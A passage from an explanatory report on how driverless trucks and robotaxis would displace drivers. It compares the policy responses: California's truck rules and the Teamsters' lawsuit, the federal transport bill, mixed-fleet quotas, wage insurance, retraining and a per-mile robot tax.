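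Places along Aurora's routes would be affected by this first. Between Fort Worth and Phoenix, a human driver has to take the required rest somewhere in west Texas or New Mexico, while a driverless truck can keep going. The truck still needs diesel, but 240 gallons at 6.5 miles per gallon would take it more than 1,500 miles, so it could refuel at the hubs at either end.

Highway towns have some advantages over Caliente. Motorists also stop there, as do local truckers and drivers hauling livestock or oversized loads, whose jobs are less exposed to automation. A truck stop close to a city might become a transfer hub, with new work inspecting trucks and moving trailers. A truck stop halfway between cities has little chance of that, because nobody needs to hand over a trailer in the middle of a trip. As in Caliente, the owner of a diner would be in a worse position than the waitress, who can at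 least take a job in the next town without having to sell anything first.

### Ride-hail drivers and big cities

Robotaxis have the opposite geography. They pay best where many people want rides close together, so operators start in the centres of large cities.

Large cities can absorb such a loss more easily overall. Waymo's California rides in September equalled the work of about 9,500 typical part-time drivers. Los Angeles County has more than four million jobs, so even if all 9,500 drivers had been there, they would have made up less than 0.25 per cent of its workforce. In Washington, DC, only about 2,500 people depend heavily on the apps, assuming the share of gig workers who work 20 hours a week or more is the same as in California.

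Those drivers also have more employers within reach than a trucker in a rural county. But they have less time to adjust, because a robotaxi service can cover much of a city within a few years and every driver there faces it at once, whereas driverless trucks are spreading one route at a time.

The damage could still be severe in particular neighbourhoods. Immigrants who drive for a living often settle near relatives and others from the same country, and many hear about the work from them. Where they do, a loss too small to notice across Los Angeles County could remove much of the income on a few streets, including money that local shops and landlords rely on. Payroll data would miss most of this loss, and commuting zones are far too large for the rest to show up.

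## Which policies move the cost off displaced workers, and do they work?

The best-supported policies are wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who take a worse-paid job after a layoff, and training for jobs in a specific industry. Economists have tested both mainly on employees, and neither on drivers who lost work to driverless vehicles. Laws that slow automation also protect self-employed drivers, but they keep freight and rides more expensive and could delay improvements in road safety. A tax on driverless vehicles could fund payments to drivers, though the rates economists suggest are low.

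| Approach | Example | Who pays | Does it reach self-employed drivers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow the change | A human required on board | Shippers, passengers and developers | Yes |
| Compensate losers | Wage insurance | Taxpayers | Rarely |
| Help them move | Retraining grants | Taxpayers | Sometimes |
| Tax the gain | A levy on driverless miles | Developers, carriers and their customers | Only if the money goes to them |

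### Laws that slow driverless vehicles

The most direct way to protect drivers' jobs is to require a human driver in self-driving trucks. Under that rule, a carrier saves almost nothing by buying one. California's legislature passed a bill requiring safety drivers, but the governor vetoed it in 2023, according to Carscoops' *Teamsters Sue California Claiming Driverless Semis Threaten 200,000 Jobs*.

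California was the only state that prohibited large self-driving vehicles, partly because unions had long objected, according to *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026). The state's Department of Motor Vehicles lifted the ban in April 2026.

Under California's new rules, a company must test its trucks for 500,000 miles with a safety driver and then another 500,000 without one before it can apply to run them commercially (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Ten trucks driving 200,000 miles a year each, the rate Aurora plans, would finish both rounds in six months, which is far too little time for retirements to absorb many job cuts. Aurora and Kodiak were among the first companies to receive test permits (Lockridge, *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California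 as Teamsters Challenge Rules*, 2026).

#### The Teamsters' lawsuit

The California Teamsters sued the DMV and other state agencies on August 5, 2026, asking the court to block the rules and declare that the state adopted them improperly. Carscoops reports that the case depends on the union's claim that the DMV skipped the formal assessment California requires for any regulation with an economic impact above $50 million in a year. That threshold is low, since 830 truckers earning $60,000 each make roughly $50 million in a year.

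The union also says driverless trucks could eventually eliminate the jobs of more than 200,000 employed semi-truck drivers in California and affect a similar number of self-employed drivers of smaller commercial vehicles. These figures include everyone who might be affected, so they are much too high as a forecast. Viscelli found only 294,000 exposed jobs nationwide.

Winning the case would probably only pause the rules, because the DMV could carry out the study and adopt them again. The study might still be useful, since an official estimate would make drivers' losses harder for legislators to ignore. R Street Institute's opinion piece *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they’re suing to stop it* (2026) calls the union's new course "obstructionist".

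#### The federal bill

Congress could weaken state limits on driverless trucks through the BUILD America 250 Act, a five-year, $580 billion transport bill. The House transportation committee approved it 62 to 2 in May 2026. *Fong Autonomous Trucking Framework Provisions Pass Committee* (Congressman Vince Fong's office, 2026) presents his provisions as a federal framework "over state laws requiring human drivers". His office also says 35 states already allow some testing or deployment.

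The bill's effect on state laws looks narrower than that. According to the law firm Sidley's analysis, *The BUILD America 250 Act*, federal regulators can already override a state truck-safety rule that is stricter than the federal one if they find that it has no safety benefit, conflicts with federal rules or unreasonably burdens interstate commerce. The bill would confirm that this power covers driverless trucks. Regulators have rarely used it, and a state law requiring a human driver would stand until they overrode it.

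The bill also contains some protection for workers, according to *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026). It would require a person on board school buses and trucks carrying hazardous materials. Remote drivers would need a commercial licence and have to work in the United States. Their time monitoring trucks would count towards the legal limit on driving hours. A committee that includes labour representatives could recommend a maximum number of trucks per remote worker.

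Even a strict limit on how many trucks each remote worker could watch would save few jobs. If the limit were ten, 100 trucks each running 200,000 miles a year would replace about 200 drivers and need only about 20 remote workers, working truckers' hours.

The on-board rule could also conflict with the bill's safety test. Manufacturers would have to show that their trucks are at least as safe as human-driven ones. Sidley asks whether excluding hazardous loads from trucks that pass this test might make those trips more dangerous. The rule is easier to defend for school buses, because someone has to look after the children.

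None of this is close to becoming law. The full House has not voted on the bill and is unlikely to before the new Congress arrives in January, according to *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* (Davis, 2026). Rick Larsen, who is expected to lead the committee next, wants to use the bill as the starting point for negotiations in 2027.

#### Uber's campaign for mixed fleets

Uber is campaigning to make robotaxi companies use human drivers too, and it has some union support. In New Jersey, its lobbyists proposed that humans drive at least 85% of each operator's rides during a three-year pilot, according to *Uber tries to slow driverless cars by siding with union* (Sellers, 2026), which draws on Financial Times reporting.

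If humans had to drive at least 85% of each operator's rides, an operator would need nearly six human-driven rides for every robotaxi ride. To comply, Waymo would have to build a network of drivers or work through a company that has one. If the 85% minimum applied to the whole market instead, robotaxis could take 15% of rides, which is about the share of spending Waymo already has in its largest cities.

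Manny Pastreich, president of the service workers' union 32BJ SEIU, said pressure from Uber and unions had helped delay the next stages of the autonomous-vehicle (AV) rollout. He isn't counting on Uber's support to last. "For AVs to scale, drivers have to lose," a former Uber executive told the Financial Times.

A simulation of New York ride-hailing suggests why a fleet of robotaxis and human drivers needs a quota to protect the drivers. Castro, Gao and Martin used 1.1 million trips from January 2020, as described in UCLA Anderson Review's *Uber’s Conundrum*. In the simulation, the platform gave robotaxis priority because it had already paid for them, so human drivers earned less and some quit. When too many passengers couldn't get a ride, the platform sent more work to humans, but only until it had enough robotaxis to manage without them.

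A quota would protect the number of human-driven rides, but companies could still give robotaxis the best trips, such as those to the airport. Drivers could also lose their protection suddenly when the three years ended.

### Is the delay worth its cost?

Delaying automation protects current workers because more jobs can be cut through retirements and resignations instead of layoffs. In the earlier example of 100,000 driverless trucks, spreading the rollout over ten years instead of five reduced layoffs from about 87,000 to about 19,000. Delay also avoids having to identify who deserves compensation.

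In Taylor and Waschik's model, slow adoption leaves households $16 billion a year worse off by 2050 than fast adoption does, and it prevents fewer than 50,000 layoffs. If each layoff cost a driver 1.7 years of pay at $60,000 a year, the total loss would be about $5 billion, spread over several years. By this rough estimate, letting the technology spread and compensating the drivers would be much cheaper than slowing adoption.

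But the model leaves out pay cuts for drivers who move before a layoff, and its gains look too large at Aurora's current prices. A saving of 8 cents a mile would barely change shop prices, although the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association told Congress that driverless trucks would "lower costs for shippers and consumers alike" (AVIA). The comparison also assumes that drivers get the compensation, but governments can easily permit a technology without paying the people it displaces.

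Safety may be a stronger argument against delay. If driverless trucks did a tenth of all trucking and had half as many fatal crashes per mile as human drivers, they would save about 250 of the more than 5,000 lives lost in trucking accidents each year. Far fewer lives are at stake now, because 200 trucks would drive about 40 million miles a year, and human drivers would average about one fatal crash at most over that distance. A short delay now would therefore lead to few additional deaths even if driverless trucks were perfectly safe, but a long delay could lead to many.

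Automated trucks have not driven enough miles to show whether they are safer. The essayist Fong argues that developers treat safety as a purely technical problem, when it also depends on regulation and social investment. Stricter enforcement against unsafe carriers could save lives without displacing careful drivers, and it could be combined with automated trucks if they prove safer.

### Wage insurance

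Wage insurance starts paying when a displaced worker takes a new job, which is when unemployment benefits stop. It makes a lower-paid job more acceptable, which helps because a driver can lose more income from months without work than from a year or two of reduced pay.

*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) examines an American wage insurance scheme for people who had lost jobs because of foreign trade. Only workers aged 50 or over qualified, so the economists compared people laid off just before and just after turning 50. Those who qualified returned to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years, mostly because they spent less time unemployed. The resulting tax revenue and savings on other benefits covered the scheme's cost.

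That is unusually good evidence by the standards of labour policy research, because people just below and just above the age cutoff should otherwise be very similar. It doesn't show what would happen if thousands of truckers in the same region received the payments at once. Some might then get jobs sooner at the expense of other applicants.

The payments would also be small compared with drivers' losses. Suppose a scheme pays half the gap between old and new pay for two years, up to a total of $10,000, roughly as the American one did. A 55-year-old whose pay falls from $60,000 to $46,000 would receive the full $10,000, about 9% of the $114,000 the driver stands to lose by 65. A 45-year-old, close to the typical truck driver's age of 46, would lose $183,000 from the same pay cut but be too young to receive anything.

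Covering younger drivers would be affordable. If all 87,000 drivers laid off in the five-year rollout received $10,000 each, the total cost would be $870 million. Employers could pay instead of taxpayers, as they did in 1960 when dockworkers gave up their work rules. But few truckers have a union strong enough to win such a deal.

### Helping drivers change occupation

Trade Adjustment Assistance, the federal programme that included this wage insurance, also paid for retraining and extended workers' benefits while they studied. Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, compared similar workers who had different chances of approval. Their chances differed because some government investigators approved more applications than others, and which investigator a group of workers got was largely a matter of chance.

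Workers approved for retraining gave up some income while they trained but earned considerably more over the following decade. The annual gain was largest in the early years and eventually faded. Retraining can pay for itself even if it doesn't permanently restore a worker's career, and a driver whose new skills also go out of date may need more training later.

The programme stopped accepting new groups of workers in 2022, when its legal authority lapsed. It wouldn't have covered most displaced drivers anyway, because they would have lost their jobs to automation rather than imports. That distinction makes little sense from a driver's point of view, and a new scheme could cover job loss from either cause.

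Training for a particular industry has some of the best results. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022) reviewed randomised trials of programmes that screened applicants, taught skills local employers wanted and helped people find jobs. Participants earned substantially more than applicants turned away by lottery. Most of the gain came from better-paid jobs rather than from more people having jobs.

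Those results may not carry over to truckers. The programmes mainly served low-wage workers, for whom almost any skilled job was a step up, and they accepted only applicants who seemed likely to finish. A 52-year-old trucker who used to earn $60,000 has more income to replace and fewer years to use the training. The programmes might do more for young people who can no longer start out as truckers.

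The federal transport bill would offer drivers and mechanics grants for training to operate and maintain driverless vehicles, according to TTNews' *What BUILD America 250 Means for Autonomous Trucking*. These jobs will be far fewer than the driving jobs they replace, so training grants for other occupations would help more people.

#### Why worried truckers may invest more in trucking

Drivers also have to want the training. *How Do Workers Perceive the Risks from Automation* (Shoag, Strain and Veuger, 2021) surveyed online 123 drivers recruited at three truck stops in Oklahoma, Louisiana and Texas. About 44% were very or somewhat worried about driverless vehicles. When asked what they would do if they had to leave trucking within a year, 22% mentioned going back to school and 32% said they would do nothing to prepare.

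The most worried drivers were also the most likely to plan to invest further in trucking, by buying a truck or adding a licence endorsement, such as permission to carry hazardous materials. These investments can make sense for each driver and still be wasteful. Shoag and colleagues illustrate this with an example of two drivers. Each gains 3, in arbitrary units, from a job in good times and can buy an extra qualification for 1.

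If trucking shrinks by half, two drivers are left with one job worth 3. If neither buys a qualification that costs 1, they get 1.5 each. If only one buys it, that driver keeps the whole job and nets 2, and the other gets nothing. So both buy it, neither gains an advantage, and each ends up with 0.5.

Mistaken beliefs about the cost of college may make the problem worse. Half the drivers thought one community-college course would cost more than $600, although the average cost after financial aid is probably close to zero. Worried drivers were more likely to plan to invest more in trucking, except among those who thought college was cheap.

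This is weak evidence, because only about 36 of the drivers counted as very concerned, and roughly half of them would have thought college was cheap. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because a driver who already wants to leave trucking is more likely to have looked up tuition.

Telling drivers the true cost might not persuade them to leave. The next table uses the paper's estimates of future earnings in today's money. In the gamble, a driver spends $5,000 on qualifications for a 50% chance of staying in trucking. If that fails, the driver takes an ordinary job for someone with a high-school diploma.

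| Choice | Driver aged 35 | Driver aged 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in trucking for certain | $718,700 | $509,000 |
| Take the gamble | $585,200 | $400,250 |
| Go to community college, if it is free | $580,800 | $363,300 |

The 35-year-old gains only $4,400 by gambling, compared with almost $37,000 for the 55-year-old, so a younger driver who dislikes risk would probably choose college. Shoag and colleagues find that younger drivers would also be better off going to college if truckers' pay stopped growing. Honest pay forecasts could therefore matter as much as information about tuition, but licence restrictions are currently raising pay, which gives drivers a reason to stay.

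Many of them would also earn less after college than they did in their old jobs. According to a review the paper cites, community college typically raises pay by $4,500 to $7,150 a year, which would make up about a third to a half of a $14,000 pay cut.

### Taxing driverless vehicles

A very small tax on machines raises demand for the workers they would replace, and little is lost because it stops only purchases that were barely worth making. The usual objection to such a tax is that it discourages useful investment. That loss grows quickly as the tax rises, so economists who support one tend to recommend a low rate.

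Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022) argue in *Should Robots Be Taxed?* that a tax on robots should be temporary. In their model, older workers in routine jobs can't switch occupations, and the income tax alone can't target help to them. The robot tax supports their pay until they retire. Young people can choose a different occupation from the start, so the best tax eventually falls to zero.

Costinot and Werning (2023), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, used estimates of how robots had affected wages at different levels of pay to calculate the best rate for a tax on robots, and found that it was no more than a few per cent. They also found that the best rate can fall as automation advances, even while inequality is rising, so a wider pay gap is not in itself a reason for a higher tax.

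A 3% tax on Aurora's subscription would come to $5,100 a year for each truck, or 2.6 cents a mile, which is about a third of the 8 cents a mile a carrier saves. The tax would raise the shortest trip on which a driverless truck breaks even from around 450 miles to around 540, so it would also slow automation on medium-length routes. Aurora might have to absorb much of the tax by cutting its fee, because carriers save so little.

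With 100,000 trucks on the road, the tax would raise $510 million a year. Less than two years of revenue would pay for $10,000 of wage insurance for each of 87,000 drivers. But if each driver had lost $114,000, full compensation would cost $9.9 billion, or 19 years of revenue.

Charging by the mile would be simpler than taxing the value of the equipment, because companies could avoid part of an equipment tax by shifting some of the price into untaxed services. But a flat charge would treat a mile in a new service the same as a mile that used to employ a driver.

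The Atlanta drivers' union wants a $1 charge on each robotaxi ride, which would replace 8% of the $12.50 from a lost trip. The same charge in California would have raised about $1.5 million in September 2026.

### Drivers without an employer

Most ride-hail drivers and all owner-operators would be ineligible for ordinary wage insurance, because it pays the difference between a worker's old and new wages, and these drivers weren't earning a wage. Extending it to them is hard, since an insurer would struggle to tell whether a ride-hail driver's income fell because robotaxis took the passengers or because the driver took a month off.

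Paying drivers according to the fall in a city's average hourly earnings would avoid that problem. But if enough drivers quit, hourly earnings would recover for those who stay, and the payments would stop just when many had lost their work. A fixed payment based on trips completed before robotaxis arrived would be more reliable. The apps already have records of those trips, and nobody could increase the payment by driving less.

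The payments would need a larger source of funding than a $1 charge. California has about 112,000 app workers, including couriers, who work at least 20 hours a week. A year of the charge at September's rate would give each of them about $160. Limiting payments to full-time ride-hail drivers in areas with many robotaxis would make the payments more useful, but would exclude people who fit part-time driving around childcare.

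The federal bill wouldn't help ride-hail drivers, because its driverless-vehicle rules cover commercial trucks and buses but not most robotaxis. Owner-operators could benefit from its training grants if the final rules admitted self-employed drivers, but the grants wouldn't cover the fall in the value of a truck, which was $40,000 in the earlier example. A delay of a few years could help someone who has just borrowed to buy a truck more than a training course, because it would give them time to pay off the loan before truck prices fell.
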